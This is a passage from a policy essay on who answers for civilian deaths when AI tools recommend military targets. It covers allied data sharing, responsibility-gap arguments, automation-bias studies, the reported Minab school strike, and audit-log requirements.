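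Rare mistakes are harder to find. If annotators had labelled one image in every 10,000 as a missile launcher when it showed a crane, the dataset would contain about 500 such images. A random sample of 1,000 would have roughly a 90% chance of containing none of them. The RAISO's delegate could do a sensible check and still miss the error, so Britain would also need to know how Ukraine labelled the images and which kinds of object were hard to label.

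*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced Britain's partnership with the United States on 22 September. It also reported that Britain had fired an American torpedo from a British-made undersea drone. A single weapon can already combine British and American equipment, so a British assurance file may need American test results.

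Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the partnership has the CDAO's office and Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce working together on "trusted and interoperable capabilities". The word "trusted" may imply assurance, but it does not specify who must be satisfied or on what evidence. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, described the partnership as still being built, so the two governments may yet agree on these points. Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to invest in mandatory testing and in transparency about how it deploys AI.

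### A strike involving three allies

The Ukrainian declaration allows the two countries to share their results with other trusted allies if both agree. In the following hypothetical case, Ukraine supplies the data, Britain builds the model and Australia carries out the strike.

The British Army trains a detector on Ukrainian images to find missile launchers in drone video. In tests, it mistakes 2.5% of civilian lorries for launchers. The Army plans to watch a stretch of front line that about 40 lorries cross each day, so it expects one false alarm a day. An analyst has plenty of time to check each one, and the Army approves the detector for this use.

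Australia then borrows the detector to watch a coastal road that carries 2,000 lorries a day. The error rate stays the same, but there are now 50 false alarms a day and the analysts have much less time for each. One evening they accept a false alarm about a lorry carrying pipes, and an Australian commander approves a strike that kills the driver.

| Step | Who has accepted or approved something | What the public rules do not require |
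|---|---|---|
| Ukraine supplies images | The RAISO or a delegate is satisfied that the data meet British policy | A named Ukrainian official to vouch for the labels |
| Britain approves the detector | The British approver accepts the risk of watching the front line | A judgement on other countries' uses |
| Britain shares the detector | Britain and Ukraine agree to share it; the RAISO should be satisfied as far as possible | A British official to accept the risk of Australia's use |
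| Australia adopts the detector | The Accountable Officer accepts its risks, limits and controls | Confirmation that Britain has passed on everything relevant |
| Australia strikes the lorry | The commander approves the target | A joint assessment of the data, the detector and the coastal road |

The Accountable Officer is the only senior owner whose acceptance clearly covers the coastal road. This officer should have compared the traffic there with the traffic in the British plan, but needed the British test results to do so, and neither country's public rules ensure that the officer receives them. The officer also knows less than anyone else in the chain about how Ukrainian annotators labelled the images.

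Each country could defend its own part. Ukraine supplied the data Britain had asked for. Britain tested the detector properly for the use it had planned, and an Australian official accepted the tool before a commander used it. The mistake came from using a detector with a tolerable error rate on a much busier road, and only Australia had to approve that use.

The commander still answers for the decision to strike, and Australia answers under international law for the conduct of its forces. A state that knowingly helps another break international law can also be responsible for that help, but this rule would be hard to apply to Britain or Ukraine if neither knew about the coastal road. Any investigation would depend on records held by three governments.

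The weak points change if the allies exchange roles. If the United States builds the detector and Britain carries out the strike, Britain's RAISO must be satisfied with both the American model and the Ukrainian data. This is a stronger check by the receiving country than Australia's settings provide. But the RAISO might find that the United States did not require any senior official to approve the detector.

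Updates to the AI make this harder still. AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has tested AI on several drones from each country flying in the same airspace. According to the UK government, a joint team retrained the AI and deployed it onto the drones, partly to identify enemy targets faster. In an operation, such a team might change the target-detection AI on all three countries' drones in an afternoon. Each country would then have to decide whether its earlier approval still applied, and the three owners, working from different rules, might reach different answers.

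The allies also have no clear public procedure for a recall. If British engineers had discovered the problem with pipe lorries a week before the strike, the British rule on unsafe systems could have required the Army to stop using its own copy, but it does not expressly require anyone to warn Australia. The Australian duty to pass on known risks applies between Accountable Officers, so it would not cover a British engineer.

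Britain's rule for handovers between its own organisations gives duties to both the sending and the receiving RAISO, and it is a useful model for allies. They could write similar duties into their sharing agreements, and also name a contact in each country, list the uses covered by the tests and set a deadline for reporting new faults. In the imagined case, Australia would then have received the 2.5% figure with the detector, and a warning about pipe lorries before the strike.

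## Whether an owner's responsibility reaches the decision to strike

In the coastal-road case, one Australian officer accepted the detector and another approved the strike on the lorry. Critics of military AI doubt that anyone answers for the driver's death when duties are divided this way. Some philosophers argue that a machine can kill in circumstances where nobody deserves the blame. A more practical objection is that the owner governs the software and the commander decides on the target, so neither is fully responsible for a wrong recommendation.

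### The philosophical argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this is fair only if that person can know how the machine will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. To that extent they have lost control, and it would be unfair to blame them. Society then has to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

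Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and considers who could be to blame. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict every choice of a system designed to make its own. The commander ordered the mission, but the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less the order determines what it attacks. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

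Sparrow's case depends on a machine that chooses its own targets. It applies much less well to software that ranks buildings for a human staff, because a person can refuse the recommendation. Matthias's point about knowledge still applies. A commander may be unable to tell why the software ranked a building highly, or that it does badly on buildings of that kind. How serious this is depends on what the commander has been told and how much time there is to check, both of which a ministry can change.

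In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four kinds of responsibility gap. Roughly, these concern who deserves blame, who can explain the action to the people it affected, who answers to the public, and who works to prevent harm. The new senior roles mostly address prevention. A British RAISO who makes sure that the Army tests its detectors does useful work, but that does not settle who deserves blame when a tested detector fails.

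### Between the owner and the commander

Suppose a headquarters uses software that ranks buildings by how likely they are to contain ammunition. It ranks a flour mill first, and the commander approves a strike that kills the workers on the night shift. The owner can show that the organisation tested the software, trained its users and recorded its limits, and the commander can show that the staff made every check the procedure required. Both accounts may be true, and the engineer whose design choice raised the mill's ranking does not know the mill exists.

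The British rules nearly state this division, since the ministry excludes operational deployment from the RAISO's role. The blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the strike. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. Elish is concerned that the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the technology's reputation survives. A major who had 40 seconds to consider the mill would be in that position.

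Several campaign groups want legal limits on military AI and do not trust a ministry's internal roles to provide enough control. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that commanders, programmers and manufacturers would probably all escape liability for what a fully autonomous weapon did, and called for a ban on such weapons. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* goes further, arguing that the rush to use AI in warfare "has to be resisted". Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require a human operator to approve every target.

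A law has advantages over a directive, because the ministry that issues a directive can also rewrite it. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover the software that ranked the flour mill. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike either, because a human approved it. Requiring that operators have enough time and information, as the American group demands, would help more if lawmakers could agree on how much operators need.

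In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) takes a position between the campaigners and the ministries. Summers accepts that Western forces cannot choose targets at machine speed and keep their present form of human oversight, and wants them to redesign that oversight. Under this proposal, allied governments would agree on which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate AI systems. In British targeting doctrine, for example, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Summers points out that no fixed rule can determine whether a strike would be wise.

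### The case that someone always answers

Ministries can reply that the division of duties covers everything. The commander remains liable for the decision to strike, while the owner answers for whether the system was fit for its use and whether people knew how to use it. The state answers for both under international law. This reply fits the positions of Britain, which denies that there is a legal gap, and the United States, which emphasizes the chain of command.

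Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a philosophical version of this reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the important question about such weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, and that some of them could. On this view, the public has a responsibility to regulate how the weapons are designed and made. An accident need not be anyone's fault, just as a well-built bridge may occasionally fail without anyone having done wrong. The comparison favours having owners, because somebody must decide what failure rate is tolerable. It offers less comfort to the families at the flour mill, who did not agree to the risk and get no benefit from the software.

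The reply works well for some failures and badly for others:

| What went wrong | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|
| The commander ignored a warning about civilians | The commander |
| Nobody taught the staff the software's known limits | The owner, or the official who had to arrange the training |
| The organisation had no process for testing the software | The owner |
| The software erred about as often as expected, but the staff had no time to catch the errors | Disputed between the official who accepted the risk, the commander and whoever set the pace |
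| Everyone took proper care and a very rare error got through | The state, and perhaps no individual |

The last row is a gap in blame, but wars have always contained such cases. A careful pilot may bomb the wrong house because of an informant's honest mistake. The fourth row is more worrying because it is likely to be much more common. There, the official who accepted the risk and the commander each relied on the other to provide the safeguard. The official assumed that analysts would have time to check, and the commander assumed that the approved software was reliable at the speed the operation required.

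In that case the owner's responsibility should reach further than the ministries' division suggests. If a targeting tool is safe only when an analyst spends ten minutes on each recommendation, that time is a condition of its safe use, just as weather limits are for a drone. An owner who approves the tool without stating this condition has left out something essential. If the commander knows the condition but allows only 40 seconds, the commander becomes responsible for cutting the review short.

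Criminal liability covers even less, because an honest mistake is generally not a crime. An employment tribunal may deal with the owner's failure instead. The state can still owe reparation, but victims have few ways to enforce it if the government denies the obligation.

### What the human check is worth

In the SIPRI analysis by Blanchard and Bruun, a false recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it. If that is right, the number of wrongful strikes depends on how often the software is wrong and how often people accept its mistakes. If software recommends 500 targets a day and 2% are civilian, ten recommendations are wrong. If the staff accept 30% of those, three wrong targets a day reach the commander. Suppose the developers then halve the error rate to 1%, so that only five recommendations a day are wrong. If the staff respond to the improvement by checking less carefully and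 accept 90% of the mistakes, an average of 4.5 wrong targets a day reach the commander, 50% more than before.

An owner who looks only at the software's test results would report progress. To know whether the whole arrangement is safe, the owner also has to measure how staff behave when they use the software, by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many they catch. These exercises give the owner evidence about operational use but no say in any particular strike.

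SIPRI's account fits best when the software wrongly recommends something. Mistakes can also arise when people rely on software to warn them and it fails to do so. If staff believe that a program checks whether target files are out of date, they may treat the absence of a warning as confirmation that the files are current. In a sense they have accepted a false output, but there is nothing on the screen for them to question.

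### Experiments on over-reliance

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of mistake in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched several gauges during a simulated flying task. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right about when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. Many students with the aid also followed its instructions when the gauges contradicted them.

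*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two later studies with a total of 558 participants. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy dropped from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

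The participants were not trained targeting staff. They saw each image only briefly and had no second source to consult, so it was somewhat reasonable to defer to someone who seemed confident. Military analysts have more information and can ask a colleague. The experiment is most relevant to rushed decisions about poor images, where those advantages are smaller.

People do not always over-trust AI, however. In an experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This gives some support to the ministries' emphasis on training, but also suggests that a one-hour introduction could increase over-reliance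 by giving staff confidence before they understand the tool's weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that accountability itself helps. In a follow-up study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of both kinds. This is a reason to make people answer for their use of AI, but the participants had to answer for their own work, and a distant general's accountability might not make an analyst any more alert.

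Evidence from actual operations is harder to interpret. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software. Two accidents are too few to show how often people defer to software, but these involved trained soldiers who especially wanted to avoid hitting friendly aircraft.

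Deferring to an AI targeting system can make identification less accurate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, the main American system, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An analyst who adopted all of Maven's answers would have done considerably worse than one who ignored it. These figures are old and a poor guide to the current system. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, warns that commanders and operators may become too willing to defer to recommendations they are supposed to verify, but it presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

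In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This undermines the claim that AI had already made strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Maven project began.

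### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), while Iranian state media put the total at 168. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, but in March a preliminary American military inquiry attributed the strike to a "targeting error" by US forces (Turse, *Pentagon Report*, 2026).

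The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been part of it. American records reportedly still listed the building as military, although Drone Wars writes that a wall had separated the two for at least nine years and that satellite images showed brightly painted walls and sports facilities. According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst flagged the changes in a 2019 note, but it never reached the people choosing targets because the relevant computer systems were not connected. If that is right, someone in the American government had the correct information for almost seven years.

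The neglect may have been partly because Iran's navy was a low priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated data that the agency had supplied, according to the newspaper's sources as relayed by Futurism.

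Central Command used the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, which attracted most of the attention. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude was one part of a much larger system. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

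The most serious allegations about Maven come from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school because military records still labelled it an IRGC facility. Drone Wars quotes Bloomberg's finding that "more than a thousand potential targets had to be reassessed and approved", and that staff did in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

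This is the same mistake the students with the unreliable aid made, but with far worse consequences. People close to Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government had primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. They also said it was not unusual for users' understanding of such tools to differ from the terms of the contract. So a lawyer could have established who had to check the data, while the officers on duty thought the software was doing it.

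Other sources reject the focus on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to people, and officials told The New York Times that it was ultimately human error. This is compatible with most of Bloomberg's account. People failed to update the record, software probably passed on the old error, and people failed to catch it. The disagreement is mainly about whether the users or those who gave them the system were at fault for the expectation that Maven would catch such errors.

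The Pentagon has not publicly named the officer who approved the target at Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same command, said in October that, in his own assessment, a human had made the final decision at Minab. No account reports that the software launched the attack by itself.

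Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The Intercept (2026) found that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials also said that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including Minab. Whoever made those cuts removed some of the people who might have noticed the school, though they did not choose the target.

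In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and another in a strike on a sports hall in the town of Lamerd. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the Minab school building the intended point of impact and rejected the explanation that a missile aimed at the compound next door had strayed. The mission did not need to show that anyone knew children were inside, because it considered the targeting of the building deliberate and thought the Americans had been reckless about what the building was.

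Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's view that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military target to be worse than negligence. Reuters later corrected its description of the intelligence behind the strike, and the corrected report, Le Poidevin's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), refers to the building's proximity to an IRGC naval complex. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) notes that the mission also drew on civil society organisations, which thought outdated intelligence and other verification failures were the most likely explanation.

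"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The United States also denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court has no automatic jurisdiction.

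The official inquiry into the Iran school strike has produced no public result. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command and has not released the general's name. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review.

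The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Nobody appears to have faced a public penalty.

Minab gives little support to the philosophical argument. On the reported facts, the error came from an old database entry, which people could have corrected by looking at recent images or reading a colleague's note. It was not unpredictable in the sense that Matthias and Sparrow meant. Many people could be asked to account for it, including the custodians of the database, the staff who reviewed the list and the officer who approved it.

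The practical objection is much stronger. Several groups had a part in the error, and each could say that another was supposed to catch it. A senior owner for Maven might have helped if required to tell Central Command, in writing, that the system did not check whether target records were current. Under the American rules, nobody had that specific duty for software that only recommends targets. Australia's rules would have required an official to record and pass on the system's limits, but the warning would have helped only if its reader took it seriously at the start of a war.

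But an owner could not have made the Pentagon publish its inquiry. The state is supposed to answer when responsibility is divided among its officials, and it has so far declined to do so over Minab. The ministries' reply depends most on the state's responsibility, and the state's failure to answer here has nothing to do with whether the machine was opaque.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Bloomberg reported that Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The function could well catch the next outdated file. Some staff had wrongly believed that Maven already did this, and they will now have a better reason to rely on it. Someone should find out how many errors the function misses before staff stop looking for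 them.

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building its own system to connect sensors, data and weapons, called the Digital Targeting Web, on which it planned to spend £1 billion under the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. Drone Wars quotes Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who co-wrote the review, as telling Parliament's Defence Committee in July 2026 that the web would support decisions, "including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". Barrons described the AI as supervised by "clever people".

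Slides about the project reportedly contain the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". On its face, this means the system carries out each step by itself unless something causes it to involve a person. That would be unremarkable for sorting satellite images. If it applied to approving attacks, the web would no longer be a decision-support system, because nobody would make a formal decision about most targets. The phrase does not establish which steps the designers had in mind, and it is not a rule of engagement. Drone Wars also cites a Financial Times headline from the summer, according to which the British military was looking at allowing lethal strikes without human approval.

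The Ministry of Defence's published policy is that weapons must not identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This may be compatible with the slogan, although it sounds like a rejection of it. In its 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry explained that such involvement could mean real-time supervision, or control through operating parameters set beforehand. An officer who decided in the morning which kinds of target the web could attack might therefore count as sufficiently involved in a strike that evening.

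Under such an arrangement, whoever defines the exceptions has much of the power that a commander has now. Suppose the web handles 600 possible targets in a day and refers a target to the commander only if it lies within 300 metres of a known school, hospital or home. If it refers 40 and sends the other 560 directly to weapons, the people who chose the distance and those who compiled the list of schools have determined what happened to the 560.

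The Minab school would have been among the 560. The rule depends on a list of protected buildings, and with a database that still recorded the school as a naval facility, the web would not have involved anyone. Exceptions work for risks that the system can detect, but people are most valuable when the data are wrong in a way that it cannot detect, and nothing then triggers their involvement.

Drone Wars estimates that if AI allowed forces to strike 1,000 targets a day, an error rate of 1% would produce ten incidents of civilian harm daily. The 1% is an assumption, and a well-designed web might have a lower error rate than people working under pressure, for example by detecting a crowd of children that a tired analyst would miss. But a lower error rate can still lead to more deaths if the number of strikes rises faster than the rate falls. If a force cut its error rate from 2% to 1% while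 going from 200 strikes a day to 1,000, its mistakes would rise from four a day to ten.

The British directive requires an account of human involvement for each agreed use, which could help here. If the team takes that requirement seriously, it will have to name who sets the exceptions and who may change them during an operation. The directive does not require either person to be a commander.

The web also crosses organisational boundaries. A Navy sensor might find a target, software run by another command might rank it, and an Army battery might fire at it. The British handover rule may not help, because only the software's recommendation passes to the Army, not the software itself. On a plain reading, the Army's RAISO would not have to accept anything, even though the Army would be firing on the recommendation of software it had not tested or approved.

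## Whether the records show who decided what

If an Army battery follows a recommendation from another command's software and hits civilians, an investigator has to work out which people and programs contributed to the mistake. Two kinds of records can help. *System records* describe the tool in general, including its risk assessment, test results, accepted limits and handover papers. *Use records* describe a single use of the tool, including the model version, the data it received, what it displayed, how long a person looked at the output, and who approved or overrode it.

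System records help an investigator judge whether the Army should have fielded the tool. They might show that a detector mistakes one lorry in fifty for a missile launcher and that a brigadier accepted that error rate. Only records of the tool's use can show whether the analyst on duty looked at the picture.

*What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a card from the British training tool, treats traceability as fundamental to accountability and recommends ways to trace outcomes back to individuals or teams. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. By that definition, a ministry needs records of decisions as well as of components and settings.

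### Files about the system

A model card is usually the quickest way to find out what a detector can and cannot do. According to Whittaker, the British AI handbook warns that model cards alone are not enough and adds data cards and system cards.

These cards can be strong evidence after a strike. If the card warned that the detector confuses drilling lorries with launchers, a commander who received it can hardly claim to have been surprised by that mistake. But teams keep updating the cards, and a warning added a week after the strike doesn't show what the commander knew beforehand. An investigator therefore needs the old versions, with dates and a list of who received each one.

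Average results can hide an important weakness. A detector that classifies 970 of 1,000 test vehicles correctly scores 97%, even if its 30 errors include all ten drilling lorries in the test. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a system card template whose entries include separate results for different demographic groups. Separate results for each type of vehicle would be just as useful here.

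*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, organises evidence under explicit claims. For example, trial reports might be filed under the claim that analysts catch 95% of false alarms. The framework includes a phase for maintaining assurance while the system is in operation. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could identify the claim that failed and check whether the evidence for it had ever been good enough.

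### Logs of use

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a format for recording automated decisions. It is not a military format, but its six groups of information suit a targeting tool well:

- **Context:** the video, maps and other data available at the time.
- **Logic:** the model version, settings and thresholds that produced the output.
- **Boundaries:** the other systems that supplied data or received the result.
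- **Quality:** signs of how good the evidence was, such as blurred video.
- **Human override:** whether a person changed or rejected the output, and whether they judged it independently.
- **Timing:** when each step happened, with protection against later tampering.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined all these elements. For example, one format for medical AI adds the time, the model version and the confidence of the result to a standard hospital log. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so later changes to old entries can be detected. The added fields do not record whether the doctor agreed with the model.

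*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* points out that many logs hold enough data to rerun a decision but too little to judge it. For example, engineers can reproduce a false alarm by running the same model on the same image, but they cannot tell from this whether the model suited the task or whether the analyst had a reason to reject its answer.

A useful log also has to include the outputs that people rejected. An analyst who accepted a false alarm after rejecting half of that day's flags was probably checking them, while one who accepted 398 out of 400 may not have been. An owner could use the same figures to spot inadequate checking before anyone died.

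### What the directives and doctrine require

The British and Australian rules require many system records but no log of each use. The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to requiring one, through a few broader duties. Staff must monitor a system's performance and surroundings at an appropriate rate. Where AI advises an operator, staff should also identify alternative sources of information to help them understand how much the AI influences the decision. A team could fulfil both duties in general terms without recording what any one operator saw.

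Another British rule probably applies only to training data. The ministry requires version control for all data that "influences the output of the AI". In a broad sense this includes the drone video that a detector receives in service, but the rule comes from a passage on preparing data for machine learning. Staff must also record where data came from up to the point when the AI takes it in, so this requirement doesn't cover what the model does with the data or how people respond.

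The Australian Department of Defence lists post-incident reviews among its controls. A reviewer could do little without records of how the AI was used, but the policy settings do not expressly require anyone to keep them. The rule on traceability may imply a log, but it is undefined.

Persi Paoli and Afina report that the 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons calls for systems that the relevant personnel can audit. Software that only recommends targets may fall outside that directive, so its records depend more on the rules for buying software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested those rules on a hypothetical program that combines data from several sensors and recommends targets. They followed the program through the planning stage, using policy documents as of November 2025, and compared it with ordinary flight-planning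 software.

The guidance explicitly covered testing of the targeting program but only partly covered data, traceability, maintenance and human oversight. No rule required the program office to link each release to the datasets, model, software build and settings that went into it, so an office could follow the rules and still be unable to tell which model its troops were using on a given day. The rules also only partly specified what should trigger retraining. One of the two researchers did all the coding, and the study does not show what real program offices do. Some may keep better records than the rules require.

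General military rules may fill some of these gaps. NATO's targeting process produces a formal order and a record of who holds engagement authority, so an investigator can probably find out who approved a deliberate strike. The UK Ministry of Defence leaves AI documentation to existing software policy in each field, and has separate policies on information and version control. Those policies may cover more than the AI directive does. However, a rule that staff must keep orders and target files would not necessarily require them to keep a record of what an analyst saw on screen.

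Doctrine appears not to have caught up. Ministry of Defence minutes from December 2025 record its AI ethics panel discussing decision-support systems in targeting. During the discussion, it was suggested that future doctrine could look at how organisations track the many smaller actions that AI informs, and how people have checked them. Earlier that year, Persi Paoli and Afina had recommended that AI systems generate detailed audit trails and that operations rooms log every order and instruction about their use. Investigators of alleged war crimes could then consult both.

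Logging rules are clearer for civilian AI. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* notes that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI, which can include software that ranks job applicants. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the requirement doesn't cover software used only to rank military targets.

### A strike on a civilian lorry

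In the next part of the invented British example, the artillery headquarters is using its vehicle-flagging tool. The Army rated the tool a moderate risk and approved it in April, relying on an analyst to check each flag against a second source.

In June the enemy begins to hide launchers under tarpaulins on ordinary lorries. The developers retrain the model to find them, and version 2 reaches the Army's five headquarters over the following week. Two days after this headquarters installs it, the tool marks a lorry as a launcher. The lorry is carrying a water-well drill with its mast folded flat along the top. An analyst accepts the flag, the targeting staff validate the target, the commander approves the attack, and the battery kills the two people in the cab.

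An investigator can trace the error from the commander's order back to the training data. The British directive does not specify who keeps most of these records, so the keepers in the table are suggestions.

| Step, from last to first | Record needed | Keeper | What nobody can know without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander approves the attack | The order and the target file as it stood then | Operations staff | What the commander knew |
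| Staff validate the target | The sources they used and where each came from | Targeting staff | Whether the sources were independent |
| The analyst accepts the flag | Times, the second source viewed, recent workload | The headquarters | Whether the analyst made the required check |
| The tool marks the lorry | The video, label, confidence and any warnings displayed | The headquarters | Whether the fault lay in the video, the model or the display |
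| The headquarters runs version 2 | The date of installation, the model version and the settings | The Army's software support team | Which model made the mistake |
| The project releases version 2 | Test results, the approval and any decision about a new risk assessment | The project team | Whether anyone noticed that the risk had changed |
| The Army approves version 1 | The risk assessment and the conditions of approval | The risk owner | Whether the approver knew how much depended on the analysts |
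| Developers train the model | The source of the images and the labelling instructions | The supplier, with a copy for the project team | Whether the model had seen drilling lorries with correct labels |

The order identifies the commander. The target file lists two sources, the tool's flag and an intelligence report, but the report was based only on that same flag. The commander thought that two sources agreed when there was only one, and no one could discover this without a record of what the report was based on.

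The log shows that the analyst accepted the flag after 11 seconds and had the second source open for three of them, which looks careless. The log also shows that the analyst was alone on the shift and that the tool had produced 90 flags in the previous hour, or one every 40 seconds. Whoever decided on the staffing therefore also has to explain that decision.

The investigation begins in September, when the headquarters is already using version 3. Engineers run the old video through the tool and it does not flag the lorry. Without an installation record, they might conclude that the tool had worked properly and that the analyst had imagined the launcher. The record has to state which version this headquarters was running that evening. The release date of version 2 would not be enough, because the update took a week to reach all five headquarters.

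Once the engineers have the right version of the model and the original video, they can reproduce the error and test what caused it. The model cannot explain its answer, but they can edit the mast out of the picture and run the model again. If the model's flag disappears, the mast probably caused the error. They cannot do this test if someone has deleted the video to save space.

The project team tested version 2 on the old test images as well as the new ones, as the British directive requires after an update. Version 2 passed because the old images included only two drilling lorries. But in service it flagged six civilian vehicles a day in the restricted area, compared with two for version 1. Even if analysts still caught 19 out of 20 of these errors, they would now wrongly accept one about every three days instead of every ten.

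This increase in false alarms might have called for a new ethical risk assessment, but the file does not contain one. The team may have considered a new assessment and decided that finding more launchers justified the increase, or nobody may have considered it. The investigator can tell these very different failures apart only if the team recorded its decision to leave the assessment unchanged, and teams often don't record decisions not to act.

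The monitoring records might reveal the problem earlier. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Staff at this headquarters had only two days to notice that false flags had risen from two to six. But the headquarters that received version 2 first had five more days of data, and the others could have learned of the problem from a shared log.

The last step leads to the supplier, which instructed annotators to label any long object under a tarpaulin as a possible launcher, without mentioning masts or pipes. The Army might never find this out if its contract gave it no right to the labelling instructions. The handover papers should list such gaps for the next owner.

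### Many small uses of AI

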